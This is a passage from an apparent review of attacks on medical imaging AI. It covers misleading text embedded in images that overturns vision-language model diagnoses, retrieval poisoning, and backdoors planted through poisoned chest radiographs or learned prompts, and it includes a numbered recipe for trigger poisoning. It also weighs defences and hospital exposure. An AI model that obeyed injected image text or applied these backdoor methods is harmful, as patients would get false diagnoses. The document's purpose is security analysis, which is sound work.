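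Zhang and colleagues then examined bleeding more closely with ten clips that showed visible bleeding and ten that did not. False text led models to miss visible bleeding and to report bleeding that was absent. Qwen 2.5-VL correctly recognised 70% of the clips without bleeding, but only 3% when the overlay said there was bleeding. Text disguised as a readout from operating-room equipment was as effective as the ordinary overlay against o4-mini-high, whose accuracy on the bleeding clips fell from 80% to 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell only from 100% to 93%, or two wrong answers in 30.

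Zhang and colleagues tested only one countermeasure, which was having the model describe the colour, flow, source and quantity of blood before giving its verdict. With this step, Qwen's accuracy under attack rose from 42% to 67%, while o4-mini-high's fell from 50% to 37%. The fall amounts to about four answers out of 30, so it could easily be chance. The models' descriptions of the blood were often wrong too, so a reviewer who read the reasoning might not find that it contradicted the verdict. Zhang and colleagues also propose checking frames for unexpected text and securing the link between the endoscopy unit and the model, but tested neither.

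A false statement hidden in an image is harder to filter out than an instruction. Software can search for sentences that address the model, but a false result attributed to another device looks like the text that medical images often contain. It is also harder to call the model faulty for relying on a false statement, because a clinician who trusts a colleague's incorrect note makes a similar mistake.

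Misleading text also changes the answers of still newer models. *MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 240 chest radiographs. Misleading referral details, earlier reports or draft notes overturned 46% to 78% of the answers that had been correct from the image alone, depending on the kind of text. About three quarters of the new answers matched the false finding in the text. The models were often wrong even without any text, and GPT-5.5 chose the right finding from 12 options only 30% of the time. Some of the changed answers therefore reflect guessing, but guessing alone would not favour the false finding so strongly.

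*AI in Dermato-Oncology* tested Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on 52 skin images with false labels placed in the images, their metadata or both. *Coupled or Independent?* (Paul, Shovo and colleagues, 2026) lists it and the surgical study among later work that found weaknesses related to the one Clusmann and colleagues reported. It also cites a study of microscope slides in which the misleading text was there by accident.

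### Image size, cropping and text detectors

The way software prepares an image affects whether hidden text works. Paul and colleagues built a system that classifies skin photographs using a search tool and a vision-language model. The search tool finds similar photographs with known diagnoses and takes a majority vote, while the vision-language model gives its own diagnosis after seeing the search results. They wrote a faint false diagnosis over the lesion and tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-Med-7B.

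When the search tool shrank the whole photograph to 224 by 224 pixels, the letters in one example were 2.6 pixels tall, too small to have much effect. When it cropped to the lesion first, they were 9.1 pixels tall, and the search went wrong as well. With cropping, the tool and the model gave the same wrong answer in 55% of all cases, compared with 35% for the whole photograph, and comparing their answers cannot catch these errors.

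The text's effect rose steeply as letter height increased from 6 to 10 pixels. If a product shrinks a radiograph from 3,000 pixels tall to 224, letters must start about 107 pixels tall to end up at 8, and a radiologist would see them unless they were very faint. A product that keeps more detail to find small nodules would also be able to read smaller text.

Cropping removed text from the margin of the photograph, where the text caused joint errors in at most 9% of cases either way. A hospital could similarly mask everything outside the patient's body, but this would not remove text written over the anatomy.

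A text detector caught 83% of the altered photographs and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones. At that rate, a clinic that takes 110,000 chest films a year would get 5,500 false alarms. The number might be higher in practice because radiographs normally carry letters marking left and right. The detector would have to distinguish expected text from unexpected text, and it might still miss an instruction well disguised as a readout.

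### Misdirecting the search for medical references

*Medusa* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attacks systems that use an image to retrieve written reports for a vision-language model. The attack adds no readable text, but changes the pixels of a healthy chest radiograph so that the search retrieves reports of pneumonia or fluid in the lungs. The attacker does not need the target's weights, but must know that the system searches by image and must compute the change on several surrogate models. On the pneumonia task with LLaVA-Med, a change of two grey levels succeeded on 98%, 14% or 48% of 100 radiographs, depending on which of three search models the system used. With a change of 32 grey levels, which would probably be visible, the rates were 99%, 87% and 93%. The paper's headline rate of over 90% therefore holds only in some settings. Older attacks also reached 95% or more on the weakest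 search model with the smaller change. Four methods of cleaning the image reduced Medusa's success to between 39% and 57%. The study tested only false alarms, so it is unclear whether the method could hide a real pneumonia.

### Products that read clinical images

Most radiology AI in hospitals does one task and does not take written instructions. This may be true even of DeepHealth's Chest XRay, a recent product built on a large general model. *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared the product in September 2026 and that it marks suspected abnormalities on the film. Text in the image might confuse such software, but an instruction to report the image as normal would have no obvious effect.

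Products that draft reports are closer to the models in these experiments. The most advanced use appears to be at Radiology Partners, a US radiology practice where, under a research protocol, Cognita's vision-language models draft X-ray and CT reports and a radiologist edits and signs every one. The company describes this use in Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency*.

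Cognita's chest X-ray model received an FDA Breakthrough Device designation in March 2026, and Aidoc (2026) announced one for its report-drafting software in June. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announces another. The designation speeds up the FDA's review but does not permit a company to sell the product. HOPPR (2026) sells other developers a model that describes chest X-rays, which they can build into their own products, so a hospital might not know from a product's name which model it uses.

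None of the attack studies tested these products. A model trained only to write radiology reports may respond less to instructions than a general chatbot does, but medical training is not a reliable defence. In the experiment by Paul and colleagues, when the search tool cropped the image first, LLaVA-Med gave consistent wrong answers 48% of the time, compared with 40% for the general model.

#### Which text reaches the model

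Text burned into an image's pixels reaches any model that receives the image, unless software crops it out, masks it or shrinks it until it is illegible. Such text is common enough in medical images that *MedQA-MM* (2026), a test set for medical models, screens its images for labels and DICOM overlays that might reveal the answer.

Text in the DICOM header reaches the model only if the software copies it into the prompt. Developers have good reason to include it, since knowing why the examination was ordered helps a radiologist and should help a model. Mosaic says its models use the previous examination and relevant clinical context. RADIN Health (2026) describes a platform that machine-reads handwritten notes, prescriptions and reports to help prepare the radiologist's report. A false line in one of these documents could affect the result without anyone altering the scan. Buyers would have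 to ask each supplier which fields the model receives and whether the software removes text from the image first.

#### What the radiologist would see

If the attacker alters the scan before the PACS copies it to the AI, the radiologist's copy contains the same text as the model's. A full sentence across a lung would look strange, but dark grey letters in the black area beside the body could go unnoticed, although they might appear when the radiologist brightens the image. Viewing software normally shows only a few header fields, so the radiologist probably wouldn't see a sentence in one of the others. If the attacker changes only the AI's copy, the radiologist sees nothing unusual except a poor draft report.

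The tumour remains visible in all these cases, and a radiologist who reads the scan carefully should correct the draft. But a fluent draft that describes the scan as normal may lead the radiologist to read it less carefully. Aidoc names automation bias, the tendency to accept what software suggests, as a known risk of drafted reports. Mosaic reports that radiologists worked 27% faster on CT and 31% faster on X-rays with the drafts. If part of that gain comes from spending less time on the image, radiologists are more likely to miss an omission in the draft.

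An investigator who later opened the file would find better evidence than a pixel attack leaves, because a written instruction to produce a normal report is hard to explain innocently. A false device readout would be easier to dismiss as a mistake.

### Skill compared with pixel-level attacks

Anyone who can edit a picture or a text field can carry out this attack. By comparison, *When Background Matters* (2026) describes a pixel-level attack on medical vision-language models that takes more expertise. It assumes that the attacker knows how such systems usually prepare images and has surrogate models to compute the pixel changes with. Medusa requires similar expertise, and its success still varies widely with the search model.

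Hiding instructions in an image does not reduce the access an outsider needs, because they must still reach the scan, the header or the link to the AI supplier. Clusmann and colleagues point to some routes that bypass the hospital's network, such as scans that outside clinics send on discs and malicious browser extensions that could change what a doctor sends to a chatbot. Someone who supplies a disc does not need to break in. A patient who wants a false result, or a clinic that wants an insurer's software to approve a claim, could add a line of text to a file they already hold. Neither could probably manage a pixel attack without expert help.

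## Backdoors planted through training data or pretrained models

A patient who can't compute the pixel changes needed to fool a model could still use a backdoor that someone else planted in it. A small square in the corner of a film can be enough to trigger the backdoor. The model passes validation because it works normally on films without the square.

### How a small square becomes a diagnosis

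Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, planted a simple backdoor in a pneumonia classifier. The training set was a public collection of 4,708 chest radiographs, shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels. The lightest version of the attack altered 1% of them:

1. Take about 47 training films that show pneumonia.
2. Put a white square, 3 pixels wide, near the bottom right corner of each.
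3. Change their labels to "normal".
4. Train the network in the usual way on all 4,708 films.

Training then minimises

(sum of L(f(x), y) over clean films) + (sum of L(f(T(x)), t) over altered films),

where L is the error, f the model, y the correct label, T the operation that adds the trigger, and t the attacker's label. The lungs in the altered films show pneumonia, so only the square tells the model to answer "normal". Learning the square reduces the second sum and barely affects the first, because clean films don't contain it.

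The table applies Tamang's average rates to 1,000 ordinary films that a hospital uses to test the model, and to 500 pneumonia films that carry the square.

| | Unpoisoned model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary films read correctly, out of 1,000 | 866 | 869 |
| Pneumonia films with the square called normal, out of 500 | about 15 | about 495 |

A hospital would normally see only the first row. The poisoned model recognises about 1% of pneumonias on films with the square. Poisoning more of the training set is riskier for the attacker because a buyer might notice the drop in accuracy. With 10% of the set poisoned, average accuracy on ordinary films fell to 75.6%.

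*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) calls this dirty-label poisoning, because the altered films have false labels. A radiologist who rechecked those 47 films would find the errors. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the square only to normal films, so every label is correct. This is probably harder to make work, because the model can predict the label from the healthy lungs and is less likely to learn the square.

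### Black pixels on chest radiographs

Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021) say in *Explainability Matters* that they were the first to study backdoors in a model that can report several diseases at once. They added a black square of 1 to 16 pixels to 40% of the training films in ChestX-ray14, and labelled each altered film with one chosen disease and no others.

At the most favourable stage of training, a square 3 pixels wide led the model to give the chosen disease a probability of at least 0.9 on 99.8% of altered films that did not show it. On clean films, the AUROC reached 0.851, compared with 0.846 in the control. The attack worked almost as well when the square appeared at random positions. A single black pixel was less reliable, and at some stages of training it had little effect on the model's ranking of the true diseases.

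The study shows that a network can learn such a trigger, but not how easily an attacker could plant it, because few attackers could alter 40% of a supplier's training films. It also shows that the trigger would be hard to notice if it were rarely used. The overall AUROC was still about 0.85 when one test film in 1,000 carried the trigger, but at most 0.76 when one in ten did.

Nwadike and colleagues also tested whether an explanation map would reveal the trigger. They used Grad-CAM, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the model's answer. In their example, the coloured area moved from the lungs to the breastbone, where the square was. A map from a middle layer of the network showed the square's position more precisely.

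This is encouraging, but the paper illustrates it with one film and doesn't report how often the maps worked. It also includes no test of a trigger placed where a radiologist would expect to see disease. To detect the backdoor, somebody would have to look at the map for an altered film. A buyer who checked the maps of clean films before purchase would not find it, and when autonomous software clears a film, nobody looks at a map.

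### The MedCLIP backdoor

*Backdoor Attack on Unpaired Medical Image-Text Foundation Models* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on MedCLIP, a pretrained model that compares a chest radiograph with written descriptions of each diagnosis and picks the closest. Few datasets contain both radiographs and reports, so MedCLIP is trained by pairing each radiograph with any text that has the same label. One false label can therefore match a radiograph with many wrong texts.

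The full attack first retrains MedCLIP's image encoder so that adding the trigger changes a film's embedding, while clean films keep the same embeddings as before. It then trains the model on some altered films with false labels. The attacker has to control the training procedure as well as some of the data.

Jin and colleagues tried two triggers. One was a square 32 pixels wide that covered about 2% of the film. The other, the Fourier trigger, blended broad patterns from an everyday photograph into the whole film. The table shows how often two versions of MedCLIP gave altered films the attacker's diagnosis, with their accuracy on clean films in brackets.

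| Test collection and trigger | ResNet version | Transformer version |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDX, white square | 99.5% (79.7%) | 99.4% (79.3%) |
| COVIDX, Fourier | 99.3% (73.5%) | 100% (77.4%) |
| RSNA, black square | 63.2% (70.6%) | 47.3% (75.5%) |
| RSNA, Fourier | 99.2% (72.4%) | 100% (72.4%) |

The black square largely failed as a backdoor trigger. Half of the RSNA test films showed pneumonia, so a model unaffected by the square might still output the attacker's chosen label on about half of them.

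The paper gives inconsistent figures for how much of the data an attacker must alter: 0.05% in the abstract, 0.5% in the main text for the Fourier trigger, and 5% in the conclusion. In a collection of 100,000 films, that would be 50, 500 or 5,000 films.

The main paper tests three defences against the white square, but explanation maps are not among them. Distorting the film before the model processes it reduced the attack's success rate only from 99.8% to 98.1%. A detector trained on 100 pairs of clean and backdoored classifiers was right 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A method that masks suspicious parts of the film lowered accuracy on clean films to 36.9%.

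### A backdoor outside the model's weights

*BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026), the strongest recent demonstration on medical images, puts the backdoor in a learned prompt and leaves the pretrained model unchanged. The prompt is a short series of numbers placed before the name of each diagnosis in the model's text input. Developers can adapt a large model to a new task by training such a prompt on very few images.

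Khan and colleagues used 32 images for each diagnosis and altered 5% of them, one or two per diagnosis. They adjusted the prompt and the trigger together until the trigger produced the chosen answer. The table gives their results on chest radiographs, including results for a repair described below. BioMedCLIP is another pretrained medical model.

| Model and collection | Clean accuracy, honest prompt | Clean accuracy, backdoored prompt | Trigger succeeds | Trigger succeeds after repair |
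|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP, COVID | 82.2% | 81.3% | 99.6% | 5.1% |
| MedCLIP, RSNA18 | 60.3% | 61.0% | 99.5% | 33.4% |
| MedCLIP, MIMIC | 58.5% | 47.2% | 99.1% | 19.2% |
| BioMedCLIP, COVID | 84.3% | 84.1% | 100% | 54.4% |
| BioMedCLIP, RSNA18 | 58.2% | 63.6% | 99.9% | 30.8% |

The backdoor usually had little effect on clean accuracy, but it lowered MedCLIP's by 11 percentage points on MIMIC, a drop that ordinary validation could reveal. The trigger is easier to see than the paper suggests. It changes pixels by up to eight grey levels, while Bortsova and colleagues could faintly see changes of about 2.5 levels on chest radiographs. The experiments also add a fixed square, 24 pixels wide, in the bottom left corner.

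Khan and colleagues repair a suspect prompt by training a new one on clean images and making it differ from the old one. On BioMedCLIP, the trigger still succeeded on 54% of the COVID films, although the new prompt had never been trained on it. The trigger therefore probably works in part as an ordinary adversarial change, misleading the unaltered model. Testing the same trigger with a prompt that was never backdoored would show how much of the effect comes from the backdoor, but the paper does not report this test.

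A backdoored prompt can also work on a different model. The success rate of the trigger and prompt made for MedCLIP fell by less than 10 percentage points on BioMedCLIP, but those made for BioMedCLIP transferred much less well to MedCLIP.

### Access to training and access to the later scan

As Chang and colleagues note, an attacker using a backdoor must control some of the training data or the model, and later an input. Years may pass between the two steps, and the hospital that buys the model may not be the one the attacker meant to target.

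However, the person who uses the trigger needs little skill and need not be the person who planted it. A dishonest clinic could paste a known trigger square into an image file it already holds. A patient might be able to wear a trigger. Metal looks white on a radiograph, so a small metal plate could imitate Jin and colleagues' white square, though not Nwadike and colleagues' black one. Neither group tested a physical trigger.

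An attacker can poison training data to make a model worse for one group of patients without needing access to later scans. In this method, which Chang and colleagues call a fairness attack, the attacker labels diseased images from that group as normal, and the model learns to miss the disease when it detects that a patient belongs to the group. The attack suits someone who wants to harm a group or discredit a supplier, but it can't change one chosen patient's result without affecting similar patients.

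An attack that lowers a model's sensitivity for one patient group is easier to find than a backdoor, because ordinary test films include patients from that group. Suppose the group makes up 5% of patients with a disease, and the model's sensitivity for them falls from 90% to 60%. Overall sensitivity falls only from 90% to 88.5%, which looks like chance variation. A hospital with enough cases would see the drop if it calculated sensitivity separately for each group. The same check would not reveal a backdoor, because ordinary test films don't contain the trigger.

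### Searching the training data for altered images

A supplier that holds all the training data can check it for a backdoor. One method, activation clustering, records the network's internal activity for every image with a given label and uses it to split the images into two clusters. Images that the network classifies as normal because of a square trigger tend to form their own cluster. Tamang's program flags the smaller cluster if it contains at most 35% of the images with that label.

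On the chest radiographs, this detection method found at least 99.5% of the altered films on average, whether Tamang had poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the set. It flagged nothing when the set was clean. On CIFAR-10, a set of everyday pictures, it found none of the altered images when 10% of the set was poisoned, although the trigger worked 97.2% of the time.

The 35% limit probably explains this failure. The attacker's chosen category started with 5,000 of the 50,000 pictures and gained 5,000 altered ones, so the altered pictures made up half of the category and the program did not flag them as a suspicious minority. An attacker can escape this check by poisoning more images, but a supplier who counted the labels might notice that one category had doubled.

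The method may also fail against backdoored prompts. Khan and colleagues found that images with their trigger did not gather in a single cluster.

### Four routes into a clinical product

**Public datasets.** A contributor could include altered scans in a new collection, or anyone could republish an existing one with "corrected" labels. A supplier can detect changes in a republished copy by comparing its hash with the original publisher's. If the original is poisoned, the hashes will match, and the supplier has to rely on clustering and on radiologists who recheck a sample of labels. Even radiologists who read every film perfectly would have about a 62% chance of missing all 47 false labels if they rechecked a random 1% of Tamang's training set.

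Jin and colleagues describe an attacker who downloads a pretrained model, adds a backdoor and uploads it to a public repository such as Hugging Face. Khan and colleagues describe a dishonest company that adapts models for customers, who supply clean data and receive a backdoored prompt. The buyer cannot inspect the poisoned images because the attacker keeps them. A signature from the original developer would expose an altered copy but would not protect against a dishonest developer. A supplier that distrusts only the prompt can train its own, which takes few resources. Replacing a whole pretrained model takes far more, and Jin and colleagues did not show whether their backdoor would survive extensive further training by a supplier.

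In federated training, several hospitals train a shared model without exchanging scans. Each hospital trains a copy on its own patients' data and sends the changes in the model to a coordinator, who combines them. A dishonest hospital, or an intruder in its systems, could send changes that contain a backdoor. Chang and colleagues cite a poisoning attack of this kind on models for endoscopic images. The coordinator cannot search the scans because it never sees them, but it can reject changes that differ greatly from those of other hospitals. An attacker who keeps the changes small may avoid rejection. Clustering at each hospital would catch a rogue employee, but not a dishonest hospital.

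An attacker can plant a backdoor through the hospital's own data only if the hospital trains its own model or returns scans to a supplier for updates. A PACS administrator could alter images, and a research coordinator could alter labels. If the labels come from radiologists' reports, someone who can change only the images is limited to clean-label poisoning. Digital signatures made by the scanner would reveal changed pixels, and comparing the labels with the signed reports would reveal changed labels. Testing each update against the previous version on the same images would catch worse performance on a group of patients, but would miss a backdoor whose trigger does not appear in those images.

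### The 2026 analysis in the Journal of Medical Internet Research

In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) argue that 100 to 500 altered samples can compromise medical AI however large the training set is. They drew on 41 earlier studies and wrote eight scenarios, which they label as hypothetical, but ran no attacks themselves. The table shows what supports their main claims about imaging.

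| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| 100 to 500 altered images are enough for convolutional networks | The main table cites BadNets, known for experiments on handwritten digits and traffic signs |
| 200 to 400 are enough for vision transformers | The main table cites a 2018 paper, which is older than vision transformers |
| The number of altered samples matters, not their share | Chiefly a 2025 study of language models |
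| An insider with PACS access makes a pneumonia model miss disease in one demographic group | Scenario |
| One poisoned pretrained model affects 50 to 200 institutions | Scenario, by analogy with the SolarWinds software attack |
| Detection takes 6 to 12 months | Expert judgement; other passages say 6 to 24 months, or 12 to 24 and more |

An appendix lists further sources, so the first two claims may have better support than the main table suggests. Tamang's result with 47 films also shows that a small number of altered films can be enough to plant a backdoor when the collection is small. Testing whether the share of altered films matters would require adding clean films while keeping the number of altered ones fixed. Neither Tamang nor the chest X-ray studies by Nwadike, Jin and Khan did this.

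Abtahi and colleagues reason that three to five passes through the data expose a model to 250 altered images 750 to 1,250 times in total, which is enough for it to learn from them. This is plausible for a trigger because training on clean films, which don't contain the square, does little to undo what the model learns about it.

The argument is much weaker for their pneumonia scenario, which uses 250 to 300 altered films among a million to make the model fail for one group. Here, correctly labelled films do contradict the falsely labelled ones. If the group had 5,000 correctly labelled pneumonia films, 250 false labels would affect only about 5% of its pneumonia cases. The model would probably still learn to recognise pneumonia in that group, so the attacker would need many more false labels than for a trigger.

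## Chest radiography and the effect of wide use on exposure

Tamang, Nwadike, Jin and Khan all planted backdoors in models that read chest radiographs, and many studies of other attacks also use these images. Researchers choose them partly because they are common and easy to download, and both qualities might also help a real attacker.

Wide use could help attackers by increasing exposure, which is the number of opportunities they have to reach a system with a manipulated image. It could also increase susceptibility, which is how likely a manipulated image is to succeed once it reaches the model. A hospital that installs the same software at a second site increases exposure by giving attackers another place to reach it, but doesn't make the software easier to fool.

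### Films, products and results that nobody checks

The health service in England recorded 50.8 million imaging tests between April 2025 and March 2026, according to NHS England's *Diagnostic Imaging Dataset Statistical Release* (2026). About 8.0 million, nearly one in six, were chest radiographs. The table shows the wait for a report on each type of test in March 2026. The figures are provisional, and the first row includes chest radiographs.

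| Type of test | Tests in the year | Median wait for a report | Reported on the same day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All X-rays | 23.4 million | 1 day | 39% |
| Chest X-rays | 8.0 million | 2 days | 28% |
| Ultrasound | 11.8 million | Same day | 94% |
| CT | 8.8 million | Same day | 60% |
| MRI | 5.0 million | 3 days | 24% |

The waiting times limit how long an attacker with write access to the archive has to find and alter a scan. The attacker usually has a day or two with a chest film and much less with an ultrasound scan. Wide use alone does not explain long waits, since MRI scans are less common than chest films but have longer waits.

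AI products for chest radiography are harder to count. The US Food and Drug Administration had authorised 1,451 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025, 76% of them in radiology, according to MyBusinessFuture's *1,451 AI-Powered Medical Products Approved in the U.S*, which credits the trade newsletter The Imaging Wire. That puts the radiology total at about 1,100, roughly twice the 531 in December 2023. The software company RT Medical counts another 69 in the first quarter of 2026, and notes that the list includes hardware such as mobile X-ray units as well as diagnostic software. These totals don't list chest radiography separately, although the American College of Radiology reported many new chest X-ray products when it updated its own directory in April 2024 (ACR, 2024).

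Europe has no comparable public database, so researchers rely on a voluntary register. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, found that it listed 173 CE-marked products from 90 vendors in March 2023. The largest group was for neuroimaging. England performs about 1.1 million brain MRI scans a year, far fewer than its 8.0 million chest films, so the number of products does not simply follow the number of examinations. Neuroimaging also includes head CT, however, which NHS England's release does not count separately. Chest X-ray products are better represented among products with a higher European risk class. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* lists 14 products in class IIb, and at least four of them analyse chest films: Annalise Enterprise CXR, CAD4TB, ChestLink and SenseCare Chest DR Pro.

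Chest radiography is also where software most clearly works with little human review. ChestLink reports normal films without a radiologist. CAD4TB, on the market since 2014, checks for signs of tuberculosis and helps decide who needs further tests. Since 2021 the World Health Organization has accepted such software in place of a human reader for tuberculosis screening in people aged 15 or over. The follow-up laboratory test should correct a false positive, but a person with a false negative may go home without one. An attacker who wants to hide the disease therefore has fewer checks to get past than one who wants to fake it.

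Elsewhere, a doctor looks at the film but no radiologist does. *When the Diaphragm Deceives*, a 2026 case report, describes one such case, in which an emergency department far from the central hospital used chest X-ray software. General practitioners often staff urgent shifts there. The software found fluid beneath the lung, and the doctors confirmed it with ultrasound. Ultrasound is a good check on a false alarm, but a doctor has less reason to use it when the software flags nothing and no disease is obvious.

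### More sites and more points of access

Suppose each of n hospitals has a probability p of leaving a usable way into its imaging network, and the hospitals are independent. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If an attacker has an independent 1% chance of getting into each hospital (an invented figure), the chance of getting into at least one is about 10% for 10 hospitals and 87% for 200. More sites therefore help an attacker who will accept any hospital, such as a criminal who wants a ransom. They don't help someone who wants to change a particular patient's result, because only the hospital treating that patient will do.

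The number of films is also a poor measure of how many entry points an intruder has. A hospital normally keeps all its scans in one PACS, so an intruder who can alter chest films can probably alter CT and MRI scans as well. Taking twice as many chest films on the same equipment adds no entry points. Chest radiography does add them when it uses equipment outside the main department, such as mobile X-ray units on the wards, or machines in screening vans and small clinics that send films to a hospital for reporting. Each machine needs a connection, and the hospital may not control the computer at the other end.

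When hospitals share an AI service, a single breach can affect all of them. All five hospital trusts in LungIMPACT sent chest X-rays to the same cloud product, so an intruder in the supplier's systems could have reached results from all five without entering any trust's own systems. This risk grows with the number of customers a supplier has, whatever kind of scan they send.

### Large public collections, and a small one

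Attackers who want to train a surrogate model or an image generator for chest films have plenty of data. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues used three public collections in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (2023): ChestX-ray14 (112,000 films), CheXpert (224,000) and PadChest (160,000). A fourth collection, MIMIC-CXR, has about 377,000, which brings the total to some 870,000.

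Some commercial products were trained on fewer films than are publicly available. Lunit trained INSIGHT CXR on 262,445 adult films, according to *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*. The films came from many regions and types of X-ray machine, and radiologists marked the position of each abnormality. The public labels are cruder. For ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert, programs extracted them from written reports, and for PadChest, physicians annotated only 27% of the reports by hand. An attacker can therefore gather as many films as the supplier used, but would find it harder to get labels as good.

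The attacker also does not have to train a model. Ghamizi and colleagues took most of their models from a free library that offers the same network trained separately on several public datasets. An attacker targeting a less popular kind of scan may have to build the surrogate model first.

The benefit of the extra films is less clear. When Bortsova and colleagues halved the surrogate's training set, their attack became weaker on eye photographs and chest films, but not on lymph node tissue. They did not test whether a surrogate trained on 800,000 films does better than one trained on 100,000. The gain at that scale may be small, particularly if the attacker's main uncertainty is the target's architecture.

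An image generator can need very little data to produce realistic breast ultrasound images. In *Ultrasound Image Generation using Latent Diffusion Models*, Freiche, El-Khoury and colleagues (2025) adapted Stable Diffusion using BUSI, a widely used public collection of 780 images, less than 1% of the number in ChestX-ray14. This took a few hours on a single graphics processor. Three experienced ultrasound scientists and a radiologist found the results realistic, and the benign and malignant tumours had the expected shapes. The unadapted model could not produce realistic ultrasound images.

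Freiche and colleagues trained a second network that makes the generator place a tumour inside an outline the user draws. An attacker could use this to choose the tumour's size and position. The training outlines came with BUSI.

They then repeated the adaptation with 20% of BUSI, about 156 images, and trained a classifier entirely on the generator's output. The classifier scored an AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of 94% on the real images from which the generator had learned. A generator that had partly memorised those images would also lead to a high score, because the classifier would be tested on images much like the ones in its training set. A test on other patients' scans would have shown whether the generator had learned what tumours look like in general.

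The small collection was enough because Stable Diffusion had already learned from a vast number of everyday pictures. BUSI's images also vary little, as Freiche and colleagues point out, which makes them easy to imitate but does not show that scans from other machines would be as easy to imitate. They saw measurement lines and writing in some generated images, like those sonographers leave on real scans.

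Large collections still have one advantage, in that they can include many images of the same person. *Jekyll* kept patients recognisable by using a network trained to tell them apart. BUSI would be a poor source for training such a network because its 780 images come from 600 women. It is enough for a forger who only needs a plausible tumour, but a large collection would be better for one who must also match the victim's earlier scans. An attacker who wants an adversarial example rather than a forgery may not need a medical image generator at all, since Prompt2Perturb used Stable Diffusion without medical training.

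### Standard positions and exposures

Mangaokar and colleagues argue in *Jekyll* that medical images are usually highly standardised in position and exposure (here meaning the X-ray dose or lighting), which makes the anatomy easier for a generator to learn and the images more vulnerable. In a standard chest film the patient faces the detector, so the heart and diaphragm appear in roughly the same place every time, whereas the layout of holiday photographs varies much more.

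The argument is sound, but it compares medical images with everyday ones. It doesn't distinguish chest radiographs from other medical images, because mammograms and retinal photographs follow strict conventions too, and Mangaokar and colleagues suggest that their attack would also work on ultrasound and two-dimensional MRI images. They did not test the effect of standardisation, for example by training one generator on carefully positioned films and another on the same number of poorly positioned ones.

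Chest films also vary with how the patient is positioned. A patient who is too ill to stand has the film taken from the front, often in bed, which makes the heart look larger. Positioning for standard films is not always correct either. Philips sells software that checks how the patient stood and reports the quality to staff, according to an FDA summary reproduced by Innolitics.

Consistent positioning also helps the defender. A radiologist or a program can easily compare two films of the same patient in the same position, and is more likely to notice a forged heart that does not fit the earlier one. Ultrasound images are much less consistent because the operator moves the probe by hand and chooses which frames to save, so two examinations of the same breast may have no matching image. This gives a forger less to match, but the operator watched the live scan, usually reports it the same day,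 and may well remember that there was no tumour.

### Shared networks in different products

One altered X-ray might mislead several products if they share an architecture or pretrained weights. Bortsova and colleagues found that, with shared pretraining, adversarial images made using a surrogate model with a different architecture could reduce a chest X-ray model's performance to chance. Popular components are therefore a weakness, and chest radiography has several.

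But a shared component is of limited use to an attacker with a single victim, mainly making the product that reads the victim's film easier to guess. An attacker who wants to cause errors in many hospitals would benefit far more, but would also need access to films in all of them.

Hospitals also buy a wide range of products. van Leeuwen, de Rooij and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical use of artificial intelligence products for radiology in the Netherlands*, surveyed Dutch radiology departments each spring. In 2020 they counted 19 installations of 7 products. By 2022 there were 68 installations of 34 products, an average of two per product. An attack that worked on only one product would therefore have reached about two Dutch departments. These figures cover all kinds of scan, only 33 of 69 hospital organisations responded in 2022, and the market may have consolidated since.

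Chest X-ray products from different companies may share an underlying model, since a supplier can build on another company's model, but they differ in what they report. Annalise's software looks for 124 findings, Lunit's looks for 10, and CAD4TB looks for signs of tuberculosis. An attacker who wants a film with a collapsed lung to look normal must keep all 10 scores low for Lunit's product and all 124 for Annalise's. Some of Annalise's findings may depend on parts of the image that the attacker never considered. Suppliers also don't disclose how they process each film, which adds to the uncertainty.

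Suppliers also trained their products on different films. A surrogate trained on public films will probably resemble a product trained mostly on public data more closely than one trained mostly on private data. A buyer could ask suppliers which data they used, but a public answer would also help an attacker.

### Whether chest radiographs are easier to alter successfully

To measure susceptibility, researchers have to attack models for different kinds of scan under the same conditions, and few have done so. The arguments about sites or customers are not evidence about susceptibility.

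Ma and colleagues, in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019), found that attacks on medical images succeed more easily than attacks on everyday photographs. They attribute this partly to the complex biological textures in some medical images, which create many regions where a small change has a large effect on the model's error. The more important reason they give is that researchers often use networks that were designed for large collections of everyday photographs and have far more adjustable parameters than a medical task needs. Such a network can fit its training images in a way that makes the error rise steeply when an image changes slightly. Neither reason is specific to chest films.

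Joel and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments separate from their tests of detectors. A change of about one grey level hardly affected a classifier of handwritten digits, which remained 99.0% accurate, and lowered the accuracy of a classifier of small everyday pictures from 86.1% to 71.9%. The same change sharply reduced the accuracy of models for lung CT, mammography and brain MRI. Some of the difference may come from image size, because the digits and everyday pictures are only 28 and 32 pixels wide, and an attacker who can change more pixels needs a smaller change to each.

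The attack apparently reversed nearly every answer on all three medical modalities, so these results are not good evidence of which is most vulnerable. Accuracy fell from 93.6% to 6.4% on MRI, from about 76% to 24% on mammograms, and from 75.4% to 25.6% on CT. If an attack reverses every answer, including the wrong ones, a model that was right 93.6% of the time will be right 6.4% of the time afterwards. The same calculation gives 23.6% for mammograms and 24.6% for CT, very close to the reported values. MRI accuracy apparently fell furthest because it started highest. Ranking the modalities would require an image change small enough that the attack fails on some images.

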